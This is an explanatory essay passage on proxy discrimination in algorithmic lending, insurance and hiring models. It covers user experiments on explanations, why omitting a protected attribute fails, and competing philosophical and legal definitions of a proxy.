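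Some participants also saw a chart explaining how far each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. When the chart showed gender counting against women, the share of participants who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. When it showed a women's college counting against an applicant, the share did not reliably change. A few participants found an innocent justification for the prediction. One wrote that "the applicant didn't go to a good college".

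After ten applicants, the researchers told everybody that the model had accepted women at about two thirds of the rate for men. They also explained to the people who saw universities that a model can discriminate through proxies. They told some of these people which colleges were associated with women and gave the rest only a general example about postcodes and race. Among those who had the charts, the share who cited unfairness rose by 22 points with the specific information and by a statistically insignificant 3 points with the general example. The people who got the general example rated the model as less fair, but they had just heard that it favoured men. Few seem to have connected this with the colleges they saw. One suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

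Trust fell once participants had both seen the charts and learned about the colleges. They became less confident in the model and felt less safe relying on it. In the version that showed gender openly, the charts made people less likely to think the model worked well but had little effect on the other measures of trust.

Noticing the bias did not lead to fairer decisions. Charts that showed gender lowered participants' acceptance of women by 13 percentage points, and charts that showed universities lowered it by 7 points. Learning about the colleges raised acceptance of women by 10 points among people who had the charts, but their decisions were no fairer than those of people who had received neither charts nor warnings. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People can also overreact to a protected attribute they can see. Goyal and colleagues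 cite an experiment by Schoeffer and co-workers in which participants who thought a model less fair overruled it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair.

The participants were not loan officers, and the researchers had invented the applicants' genders and universities. The researchers also tested only one proxy, and some people will recognise a women's college by its name. Obscure proxies, such as a pattern across dozens of purchases, are presumably harder to spot. It is less clear that people react to obvious proxies without help. Neighbourhood, the proxy in the insurance experiment, is one of the most familiar, yet many liberals used it until someone gave them the racial figures. However, the zones had no names, so participants could only have guessed their racial makeup. The evidence fits the view that people react when someone tells them about a proxy's link with a protected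 attribute, and often miss the link otherwise.

An explanation that omits the link may even reassure them. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, found mixed results. Transparency made an algorithm seem fairer in one study and had no significant effect in another. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested an extreme case, a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everybody else would pass. Because few candidates fail, it was right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone.

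The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the help of the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's details, a second also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus charts and profiles of similar candidates. The information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The third group agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others, and reported more trust in it than the first group. Of the 28 people in the first group, 12 noticed a problem involving race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants worked out even part of what the predictions were based on. The sample was small, but the experiment shows how an explanation can conceal the use of a protected attribute. Because the researchers designed the explanations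 to mislead, it does not show how people would have reacted to an honest one.

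## Why leaving out the protected attribute does not remove its influence

A lender can make a tool blind to race by deleting the column for race before training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes this approach, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective because other features can reveal the same information. Nyarko and colleagues found that most people prefer a tool that is blind to race when they know nothing else about it.

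Training uses proxies for the protected attribute because they reduce the model's error. A model with two features is enough to show how much weight these proxies gain.

### Deleting one column

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine clerks who set the interest rates on loans. Some clerks start from a base rate, b, and charge less to people with higher salaries, x₁. Others also charge white applicants less than everybody else, so their rates follow the formula

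Y = b − x₁ − A

where A is race, with a positive value for white applicants and a negative value for others. Each loan file also contains x₂, a number for the postcode that is higher in wealthier districts. These clerks ignored it.

To keep the algebra short, we scale salary, postcode and race to each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and assume that salary is unrelated to either race or postcode. Postcode and race have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

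A lender now trains a model to reproduce the discriminating clerks' rates. Given all three columns, training recovers the clerks' formula and gives postcode no weight. Without the column for race, the model can still match the part of each rate that came from salary, but it has no direct way to match the part that came from race. Suppose it gives postcode a weight of w, so that it predicts b − x₁ − w·x₂. Its error on any one loan is then w·x₂ − A, and the average squared error is

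w² − 2rw + 1

This equals 1 if the model ignores postcode. It is smallest when w = r, where it equals 1 − r², so training ends with

b − x₁ − r·x₂

If r is 0.6, the model gives a weight of 0.6 to postcode, which the clerks never looked at. A clerk who wanted to discriminate but could not see race might deliberately use a similar rule, charging b − x₁ − x₂, which Grabowicz and colleagues identify with redlining. The model ends up with nearly the same rule simply because that rule reduces its error.

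Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, quote the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, who call this "classic omitted variable bias". The weight of r is wrong as an estimate of how postcodes affected the clerks' rates, since the true effect was zero. But no other weight predicts better without the column for race, so more data or more careful training would not remove it.

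Deleting the column still narrows the gap in rates between races. People of a given race have an average postcode value of r·A, so the average gap in the blind model's rates is r × r = r² times the gap in the clerks' rates. That leaves 36 percent of the original gap when r is 0.6 and 81 percent when r is 0.9. The blind model also charges white applicants in poor districts more because of their neighbours' race, and charges some applicants of other races in wealthy districts less than the clerks would have.

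Grabowicz and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data with yes-or-no outcomes. As they raised the correlation between one feature and the protected attribute, that feature's influence grew in the models trained without the attribute.

Leaving out race can also change the weight on a feature unrelated to race. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that salary is unrelated to race but has a correlation of 0.5 with postcode. Training then gives postcode a weight of about 0.67 and cuts the weight on salary from 1 to about 0.67. A well-paid person may live in a wealthy district because of their pay, so their address is weaker evidence that they are white. Taking salary into account makes postcode a better guide to race, but the model's weight on salary becomes less accurate.

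### The guess inside a blind score

The same thing happens with any number of features and any kind of model. If a blind model predicts as well as its features allow, its score for a person is

E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a | X)

E[Y | X, A = a] is the average outcome among people who have these features and belong to group a. P(A = a | X) is the chance that someone with these features belongs to group a. In effect, the model uses the permitted features to estimate how likely the person is to belong to each group, and then averages the groups' outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

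The formula is a standard identity in probability and does not depend on the model's internal workings. A real model only approximates it and need not contain anything labelled as a guess about race.

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an imaginary health insurer that may not use gender. In its records, women make more claims than men, and they are 85 percent of smokers but 30 percent of non-smokers. A model that leaves out gender predicts 22.9 claims per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers, so smoking seems to add 5.3 claims per 100 people. But smoking adds only 2.7 claims per 100 among women and 0.7 among men. Much of the extra charge for smokers therefore arises because most of them are women, who make more claims.

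Leaving out the attribute can also hide a feature's real effect, as Lindholm and colleagues point out. If women made up 30 percent of the smokers and 85 percent of the non-smokers, and the claim rate for each combination of sex and smoking status stayed the same, the blind model would predict 18.9 claims from every 100 smokers and 20.6 from every 100 non-smokers. Smokers would get a discount, even though smoking raises claims among both women and men.

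### One blind model, two explanations

The formula suggests that a guess about group affects the score only if the features carry information about the group and the group predicts the outcome among people with the same features. Someone looking at a blind model cannot check the second condition, as a new lending example shows.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 borrowers, half from group 1 and half from group 0. Eighty percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0 live in the north, and everyone else lives in the south. In the first version of this example, 10 percent of group 1 and 5 percent of group 0 default, regardless of where they live. In the second version, 9 percent of borrowers in the north and 6 percent in the south default, regardless of their group.

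| Borrowers | Number | Defaults in version one | Defaults in version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, group 1 | 4,000 | 400 | 360 |
| North, group 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 90 |
| All in the north | 5,000 | 450 | 450 |
| South, group 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| South, group 0 | 4,000 | 200 | 240 |
| All in the south | 5,000 | 300 | 300 |

A blind model that uses only location learns from the totals for each area, which are the same in both versions. It gives everyone in the north a score of 0.09 and everyone in the south a score of 0.06.

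In version one, the northern score is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, because 80 percent of northern borrowers belong to group 1. Location predicts default only because it indicates group. A northern borrower from group 0 has a 5 percent chance of defaulting, but the model scores her at 9 percent because most northern borrowers belong to the other group. A southern borrower from group 1 is scored at 6 percent, although his chance of defaulting is 10 percent.

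In version two the same score comes from 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.09. The features reveal just as much about the group as before, but the guess now averages two equal numbers, so it has no effect. Location matters in itself, perhaps because a large northern employer has closed, and every score is right. (Whether version two involves a proxy at all depends on the definition.)

Leaving out the group makes predictions less accurate only in version one, where a model with access to the group could have given everyone the correct 10 or 5 percent. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) lists this loss of accuracy, which can affect every group, as a common criticism of leaving attributes out.

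The lender's decisions do not distinguish the two versions either. In both, if it refuses everyone with a score above 0.08, it refuses 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0. To find out which version is true, someone has to know each borrower's group and compare members of different groups who live in the same area. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* that an insurer's prices do not generally reveal how far the features it uses act as proxies for a protected attribute.

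Many real features probably fall between the two versions. In one example from Lindholm and colleagues, a feature X takes values from 0 to 1, and a person's chance of belonging to group 1 is equal to X. A policy costs the insurer ½ + X + A on average, where A is 1 for group 1 and 0 for everyone else. If the insurer leaves out A, its best prediction of the cost is ½ + 2X. Half of the weight on X reflects the feature's own effect, and the other half comes from using X to predict group membership. An insurer that saw only the weight of 2 could not tell how much of it came from each.

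A feature can predict an outcome because it stands in for one protected attribute, while also being correlated with another that doesn't explain its predictive power. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that promotes African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model included everyone's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims. If it included everyone's race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before, even though the higher prices fall mainly on African Americans.

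### Many weak traits

An auditor would check postcode first, but a model may have hundreds of other features, most of which reveal very little about a person's group. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* warns that several features that are each slightly predictive of a protected attribute may together predict it accurately.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0 buy a certain brand of coffee. Guessing that coffee buyers belong to group 1 and everyone else to group 0 is right 60 percent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

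Suppose there are other traits that are just as weak, and that within each group they are independent, so that people with one trait are no more or less likely to have another. Each trait a person has multiplies the odds of belonging to group 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each trait the person lacks divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, someone with 6 traits out of 10 has two more than they lack, so the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1. Someone with 60 out of 100 has the same proportion of traits but 20 more than they lack, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1.

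The next table gives the share of people whose group these traits identify correctly. The last column gives the difference between the two groups' average blind scores if default depends only on group, as in version one of the lending example.

| Number of traits | Groups identified correctly | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10 | 73% | 1.5 percentage points |
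| 100 | 98% | 4.7 percentage points |

A model given group membership would produce a gap of 5 points. With a hundred other traits in the model, leaving out group membership barely changes that gap. But adding or removing any one trait changes a person's score by at most one percentage point, so an auditor who checked the traits one at a time would find nothing alarming.

Real traits overlap, which makes them less revealing than this. Someone who shops in a district probably also lives near it and uses its gym. If the hundred traits were just ten traits recorded ten times each, they would identify no more people than those ten. A model also needs many past cases to learn a hundred small weights reliably, so the traits are less likely to stand in for the protected attribute at a lender with a few thousand old loans than on a platform with millions of users.

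Facebook, for example, has that much data. It designed its "Special Ad" audiences to ignore gender and age, but in a 2019 audit cited by Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), these audiences were as skewed by gender as its ordinary audiences and almost as skewed by age.

### Banning the obvious proxies

Lawmakers have sometimes banned the best-known proxies along with the attribute itself. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops employers and health insurers from using genetic test results, family medical history, participation in genetic research or visits to a genetic counsellor. In 2019 New York and California extended their definitions of race to include hair texture and hairstyles. Such rules make it harder for a person who wants to discriminate to find a pretext. Prince and Schwarcz argue that they do little to stop a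 model from discriminating, because it will use less obvious proxies such as viewing habits or purchases of hair products.

In the example of the clerks' loans, let r, the correlation between race and postcode, be 0.6 again, and add a feature, x₃, for where an applicant shops. This feature is related to race only because people tend to shop near home. Its correlation with postcode is 0.7, so its correlation with race is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. While the model has the postcode, training gives x₃ a weight of zero because it doesn't improve the predictions. If a regulator bans postcodes, retraining raises that weight to 0.42. A lender that tested x₃ before the ban would have found that it had no effect on rates.

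The ban did weaken the guess, because postcode removed 36 percent of the squared error that came from not knowing race and shopping removes only 18 percent. Banning the best proxies may therefore help a good deal when a lender uses a few features. It helps much less when the information is spread across many weak traits. If the lender deletes 50 of the 100 traits, it can still identify 92 percent of people correctly from the remaining 50.

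Deleting features also throws away information unrelated to the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues compare two features a health insurer might use, native language and diabetes. If only members of one ethnic group speak a certain language, native language reveals little except ethnicity, so the insurer loses almost nothing by dropping it. Diabetes may also be more common in some ethnic groups, but it leads directly to medical bills, so an insurer that dropped it would know less about the costs of patients in every group.

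Prince and Schwarcz call substitution by AI "virtually inevitable", but only for attributes with predictive information that the model cannot get more directly from other permitted data. Adding a feature that provides this information directly can therefore reduce substitution more than deleting proxies does. Suppose that the groups in version one default at different rates only because their savings differ. Whatever their group or area, 12 percent of people without savings default, compared with 4 percent of people with savings. Three quarters of group 1 have no savings, compared with one eighth of group 0, which produces the original default rates of 10 and 5 percent. Once the model receives savings data, location adds no information about default, so giving it weight in training would not improve the model's predictions.

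The northern borrower from group 0 would no longer get a worse score because of her neighbours' group. But the gap between the two groups' average scores would grow to 5 points, from 1.8 when the model used only location. The change would satisfy someone who objects mainly to using the attribute, but not someone whose main objection is to unequal results.

### When the past outcomes are unfair

In the savings example, the groups really did default at different rates. In the clerks' loans, however, Y was the interest rate a clerk had chosen, and the clerks themselves created the gap between the races. Training treats both kinds of gap the same way.

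Suppose an employer's staff come from the same two groups, live in the same two areas, and are equally good at their jobs. Managers rate 40 percent of group 0 as strong, but only 30 percent of group 1. The employer trains a blind model on these ratings to choose among new applicants, with location as the only feature. By the blind-score formula, northerners get a 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 percent chance of being rated strong, and southerners a 38 percent chance. This difference reflects only how managers rate the two groups, since location does not predict how well people work.

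Unlike savings in the loan example, an accurate record of job performance would not fix this problem. The two groups perform equally well, so no accurate measure of their work can explain the difference in their ratings. Group membership would still predict the ratings however much the employer knew about the work, and training would still give weight to any feature that reveals it. Collecting more features can make matters worse, because the model can reproduce the managers' prejudice more exactly when it predicts group membership more accurately.

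The usual check on a model's quality would not reveal the problem either. The employer would test the model on ratings kept out of training, but the same managers gave those ratings, so a model that had picked up their prejudice would score better than one that had not.

Unfairness can enter through the features too. Grabowicz and colleagues consider a salary that is itself partly the result of discrimination, so that x₁ = s + A, where s stands for a person's skills. A clerk who charges b − x₁ without considering race then gives white applicants a lower rate than others with the same skills. The discriminating clerks charge b − x₁ − A, which equals b − s − 2A, so race counts twice, once through the employer and once through the clerk. Suppose skills and race are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a lender trains a linear model on these clerks' rates with salary as its only feature,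 the best-fitting formula is b − 1.5x₁. Leaving out race raises the weight on salary from 1 to 1.5 because salary carries information about race.

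## What makes one trait a proxy for another

A model trained on the discriminating clerks' rates gives salary extra weight because salary carries information about race. One person might call salary a proxy for race for that reason. Another might object that salary also reflects skills, or that nobody chose it for what it reveals about race. They disagree about what a proxy is, and a lender that has promised to remove proxies from its model must first decide what counts as one.

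### Capacity and use

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes a proxy's capacity from its use, both of which come in degrees. Capacity is how accurately someone could infer the protected attribute from the proxy, as in "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending". Use is how much the proxy changes a model's score, as in "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race".

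A feature can be capable of predicting a protected attribute without a model ever using it that way. Weerts and colleagues note that a modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from photographs of faces, but this doesn't mean that every system that works with such photographs puts a racial group at a disadvantage. There is even less cause for concern when a model uses a feature that can't predict the protected attribute. If missed payments are equally common in every racial group, a model can rely on them heavily without gaining any information about race.

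The definition of use leaves open what else may change when P changes. Suppose an employer's model gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Computer science students gain programming experience while they study. If an auditor changes only an applicant's subject, the score hardly changes. If the auditor also adjusts the applicant's experience to what it would have been with the other degree, the score changes considerably. Weerts and colleagues use this example to explain a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), under which the model may count as using degree subject despite giving it almost no weight.

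A trait may not seem to be a proxy even when it has the capacity to reveal a protected attribute and a model uses it. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts who will get sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test. The gene variant is associated with race, so the test has some capacity to reveal race, and the model relies on the test. It would still be odd to call the test a proxy for race, because it detects the cause of the disease. Another example is a model that predicts which exit a customer will use to leave a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. The customer's locker room reveals their sex almost perfectly, but it helps the model because of where it is in the building.

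In both examples, the model would have used the feature regardless of what it revealed about A. Most definitions of a proxy therefore add a condition about why P correlates with A, or why the decision-maker uses P.

### Five definitions

The simplest definition adds no such condition. P is a proxy for A if the two are correlated, so that learning P changes the probability of A:

Pr(A = a | P = p) ≠ Pr(A = a), for some values a and p

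*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives two features that might be proxies: having attended a particular high school, which may correlate closely with race, and having taken paternity leave, which may correlate closely with sex.

The formula's result depends on which people we count. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with A is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a firm sells a hiring model worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which of these correlations matters. The result also depends on which features we combine. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that used to admit only boys. Once many girls have graduated, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but anyone who attended and is over a certain age is almost certainly male. *Now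 You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports a distinction between simple proxies, which are single features, and complex proxies, which are sets of features such as attendance and age. With so many populations and combinations to choose from, Tschantz warns, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses a narrower definition, which requires a proxy to correlate with A and also influence the model's output. According to Tschantz, it also requires P and A to predict each other. In the perfect case, there are functions f and g such that A = f(P) and P = g(A) for everyone. The locker room at the gym meets this condition. An individual locker does not, because its number reveals the customer's sex but the customer's sex does not reveal the number. That looks like the wrong result,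 since people worry about proxies because they reveal A, and whether A predicts P seems irrelevant. Datta and colleagues told Tschantz that a model can compute the locker room from the locker number, and that the locker room is then the proxy.

Prince and Schwarcz ask why P is useful. A practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination, in their definition, if its usefulness to the decision-maker derives "at least in part" from the fact that it has this effect. This can happen because the decision-maker wants to harm the group. It can also happen without any such wish, when A predicts something the decision-maker cares about and no permitted feature captures the same information more directly. For this second kind, Tschantz states a condition that amounts to

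Pr(Y | A, P) = Pr(Y | A), but Pr(Y | A, P) ≠ Pr(Y | P)

A trait P is a proxy for another trait A if P adds nothing to our prediction of the outcome once we know A, but A still improves the prediction once we know P. A sickle cell test is therefore not a proxy for race, because its result adds a great deal to the prediction even when we know a person's race, and race adds little once we have the result.

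Weerts and colleagues illustrate the condition with car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men, so an insurer that cannot use sex might find that part-time workers make fewer claims because more of them are women. Part-time work is then a proxy for sex. Suppose instead that education makes people less religious and also changes the vocabulary in their job applications. An employer's model that uses vocabulary to predict who is qualified may put religious applicants at a disadvantage, but religion is not what makes vocabulary useful for the prediction, so vocabulary is not a proxy for religion.

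The formula is stricter than Prince and Schwarcz's definition because it requires all of P's usefulness to come from A, while theirs requires this only "at least in part". In an earlier example, half the weight on an insurer's feature came from the feature's own effect on costs and half from what it revealed about group membership. That feature meets their definition but not the formula.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* objects that under a definition of this kind, whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on the prediction task. A postcode might be a proxy for race when a model predicts loan default but not when it predicts flood damage. This is inconvenient for a firm that wants to check its features once and then reuse them, though it is less of a problem for an applicant complaining about a particular refusal.

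Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy in terms of causes. As Tschantz quotes them, a proxy is "nothing more than a descendant" of the protected attribute A in a causal graph "that we choose to label as a proxy". A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a descendant of A is anything reachable from A by following the arrows. If being a woman makes someone more likely to work part-time, part-time work is a descendant of sex. In the example above, vocabulary is not a descendant of religion, because education affects both and neither affects the other.

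Tschantz gives a counterexample, based on a practice attributed to Walmart, in which an employer tries to avoid people with high healthcare costs by checking whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness seems to be a clear proxy for low healthcare costs, but it doesn't meet the definition, because good health causes both and neither is a descendant of the other. The last words of the definition are also a problem, because descent only makes a feature eligible, and somebody still has to choose which descendants to label as proxies.

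In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (published in full in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Johnson (2024) argues that whether one trait is a proxy for another depends on whether discrimination explains why an algorithm selects the people it does. According to the full paper, as quoted by Hellman, a decision-maker's use of the trait must pick out the people it does because of "a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group. Johnson had earlier described proxies as attributes that correlate with sensitive ones, but she now calls the focus on correlation a red herring.

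The subtitle of Johnson's paper, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", plays on two meanings of "intentional". In everyday English the word means deliberate, but philosophers of mind also use it to mean being about something, as a map is about a city. Johnson claims that a feature in a model can be about race even though nobody meant it to be. She draws on theories in which a representation's history helps determine what it represents. A portrait, for instance, is of the person who sat for it, even if it looks more like the sitter's brother. In her view, correlation likewise does not settle what a proxy represents.

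The definition can therefore apply even where the proxy no longer correlates with the protected trait. Suppose that lenders refused credit to a Black district for decades, its buildings decayed, and its Black residents later moved away. A model that lowers scores there today may do so because of the old refusals. On Johnson's account, the postcode could still be a proxy for race, although the people the model now harms are mostly white. This is easier to accept if one thinks of a proxy as a way for old discrimination to keep operating than if one thinks of it as a way to tell who is Black.

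The fifth definition comes from American constitutional law. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs. The armed forces barred women from most positions at the time, and 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it. Hellman restates this as a theory of proxies, in which P is a proxy for A only if someone selects P because of its correlation with A.

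The Court reasoned similarly about age in Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss. An employee said his firm had dismissed him because his pension was about to vest. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. But it said pension status may be a proxy for age if an employer targets it on the assumption that employees with that status are likely to be older.

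An employer can be wrong about such an assumption. Tschantz considers measuring correlation by what decision-makers believe instead of what is true. This would cover people who act on false stereotypes, but Tschantz notes that bigots could then "think proxies into existence".

### Six cases

In three of the cases below, a model learned to use the feature. A blind lending model gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, so Black and Latino borrowers lose access to loans. An insurer that is barred from using genetic information charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. A hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two American women's colleges, after training on the decisions of managers who preferred men.

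In the other three, people chose the feature. Massachusetts favours veterans. An employer rejects pregnant applicants to avoid paying for their leave. A university favours applicants who would be the first in their families to graduate, because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students.

Hellman gives several of the verdicts in this table, and the rest come from applying the definitions to the facts as described.

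| P and A | Correlated with A | Useful because of A | Caused by A | Past discrimination explains it | Chosen for its link to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, race | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support group, genetic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Women's college, sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Veteran status, sex | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Pregnancy, sex | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
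| First-generation status, race | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

Correlation is the same in all six cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Causal descent does little better, and a feature with a "yes" in that column can be a proxy but need not be one. First-generation status is unclear because an applicant's race cannot have stopped her parents from going to college before she was born. Her parents' race may have affected both their education and hers, and whether that counts as descent depends on whose race A refers to.

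A postcode's power to predict repayment comes only partly from its correlation with race, because postcodes also correlate with wealth and income, which predict repayment among people of the same race. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring all of a proxy's predictive power to come from the protected attribute, and concludes that they would not count postcodes as proxies for race. But their phrase "at least in part" suggests that they would, as long as adding race to the model reduced the weight on postcode. In the lending example, adding race would have removed all of that weight in the first version and none in the second.

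By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, pregnancy is not a proxy for sex when an employer rejects a pregnant applicant to avoid paying for leave. Pregnancy predicts leave just as well when every applicant is a woman, so telling the employer each applicant's sex would not make it any less useful. Yet most people would call the rejection sex discrimination, and Weerts and colleagues give pregnancy as their first example of a criterion that European judges consider inextricably linked to sex. The definition fits features that are useful because they reveal the protected attribute, but a woman can be rejected for being pregnant even though the employer learns nothing new about her sex from the pregnancy.

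The historical account and the Feeney test give different results in Feeney itself. The military's exclusion of women explains why a preference for veterans picks out men, which seems to be the kind of explanation Johnson has in mind. Women's colleges probably also qualify as proxies under the historical account, since many of them opened when other colleges refused to admit women. The support group does not qualify, as Hellman points out, because people with a genetic disease and their families would probably look for company even in a society that had never discriminated against them. Pregnancy is a doubtful case because discrimination does not explain why the people who get pregnant are women, though it may explain why employers organised work around people who don't get pregnant.

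The only "yes" in the last column is for a university trying to admit more students from minorities. If only deliberate choices create proxies, machine learning involves hardly any, because nobody told the models to look for substitutes for race or sex. Some American lawyers think this is the right result. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny* quotes a definition by Somin and Wilcox that covers any use of a non-racial characteristic associated with race "to achieve a racial result". In July 2025 the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told organisations that receive federal funds that neutral criteria functioning as proxies are unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by race. Hellman replies that under existing law such an intention is necessary for a proxy, but it is unsettled whether it is enough.

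The columns for correlation and causal descent describe the trait itself, while the other three describe a particular use of it, so the same postcode can be a proxy when one lender uses it but not when another does. If a 1930s official excluded a district because Black families lived there, the "no" in the first row would become a "yes". A regulator who published a list of forbidden proxies would therefore be relying, perhaps unknowingly, on correlation or causal descent, the two definitions that distinguish least between the cases.

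### Judging P as if it were A

Hellman doubts that examples like these can show which definition is correct. People use the word "proxy" in all of these senses, and she sees nothing in the world that a definition has to match. She suspects that readers who hesitate over the support group are instead asking whether an insurer that penalises membership should be held responsible as if it had penalised the gene.

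Hellman proposes that P is a proxy for A, in the sense that matters, when people should judge a decision based on P as if it were based on A. Under this definition, a lender that uses a proxy for race must offer as strong a justification as it would need for using race itself. The lender may occasionally have one, so calling a trait a proxy does not mean that using it is wrong. Hellman calls her concept "weakly moralized" for this reason.

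Whether something is a proxy in this sense depends on the purpose of the practice, as Hellman shows with an example about voting. Sarah cannot attend a meeting of her club, so she signs a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, whether or not his opinions correlate with hers. Suppose instead that the club's president chooses Sarah's proxy and that she cannot tell this person how to vote. Under the rules, this person is still her proxy. But a vote is supposed to express the voter's own will, so nobody should treat this person's vote as hers. We need to know what voting is for to reach that conclusion. Similarly, Hellman argues, we cannot say what a proxy for race is without saying what discrimination is and why the law protects race.

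People disagree about what it means to discriminate by a trait, and therefore about what makes another trait a proxy for it. Suppose Jack has one job to offer and two candidates, Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack consciously rejects race as a reason for choosing anyone, but without noticing it he sees Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is Black, and he hires Jane. Jack has not discriminated by race if discrimination means treating a trait as a reason, but he has if it means that the trait caused the treatment. The first view leads to the intentional definition of a proxy, under which learned models have almost no proxies because they have no reasons of their own. Hellman allows that someone could argue that certain processes in a model are close enough to acting for a reason. The second view is compatible with the statistical and historical definitions as well.

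The causal view of proxies rules out very little by itself. Race affects income, through discrimination at work or worse schooling, and income affects whether people repay loans. Income therefore counts as a possible proxy for race, yet a lender can hardly do without it. Narrowing the set of possible proxies requires considering why race is protected.

Hellman objects to discrimination because of what it expresses, so for her a proxy must express much the same thing as the attribute it stands in for. She applies this to three of the cases:

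- A women's college is a proxy for sex. People know Wellesley as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women.
- A postcode is plausibly a proxy for race, but the case is closer. A postcode is a very different trait from race, but exclusion by district has a history tied to race, and people's awareness of that history affects what the exclusion expresses.
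- First-generation status is not a proxy for race, even when a university chooses it in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Using race to decide admissions is much more likely to express contempt for the people selected.

The last verdict contradicts the intentional account, which counted only first-generation status as a proxy. Hellman roughly agrees with Johnson about the postcode, but for a different reason. Johnson holds that past discrimination makes the postcode a proxy, while Hellman holds that it does so only if people still associate exclusion by postcode with race, so discrimination that people had forgotten would not count.

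Under other theories of why discrimination is wrong, we would classify the cases differently. If discrimination is wrong because it widens a gap that earlier discrimination created, income becomes a serious candidate for a proxy, and a preference for first-generation students is no cause for concern. Postcodes would count for Moreau, who stresses people's freedom to live as they choose. Prince and Schwarcz think that laws against rational discrimination are mainly meant to prevent certain outcomes, such as people with worrying genetic results struggling to find work. A proxy that brings about the same outcome defeats the law's purpose, whatever the proxy expresses, so the support group would clearly count.

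Hellman's account has most trouble with proxies that people can't see. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, few participants seem to have connected women's colleges with sex until the researchers explained which colleges they were. A pattern spread over a hundred purchases has no public meaning, so if a model used one to infer race almost perfectly, it is hard to say what refusing those shoppers would express. Yet this is the situation that most worries critics of blind models. According to Tschantz, Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole argue that hidden proxies are too covert to reinforce negative attitudes towards a group, and they hesitate to condemn their use. But they also think the situation is unstable, because somebody will eventually notice the pattern. Hellman could say that the pattern becomes a proxy once people know about it, though the applicants it had already excluded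 might reasonably feel that this came too late.

### Does Johnson's theory rest on moral judgement?

Johnson says she is describing what a proxy is, leaving aside what anyone should do about it. Hellman doubts this because of how Johnson tests her theory. When using a feature feels "morally dubious", Johnson takes this as a sign that the feature is meaningfully connected to the protected group. Hellman objects that such feelings probably respond to whether people should treat the feature as if it were the protected attribute. A theory built to fit those feelings may therefore describe a moral concept of a proxy after all.

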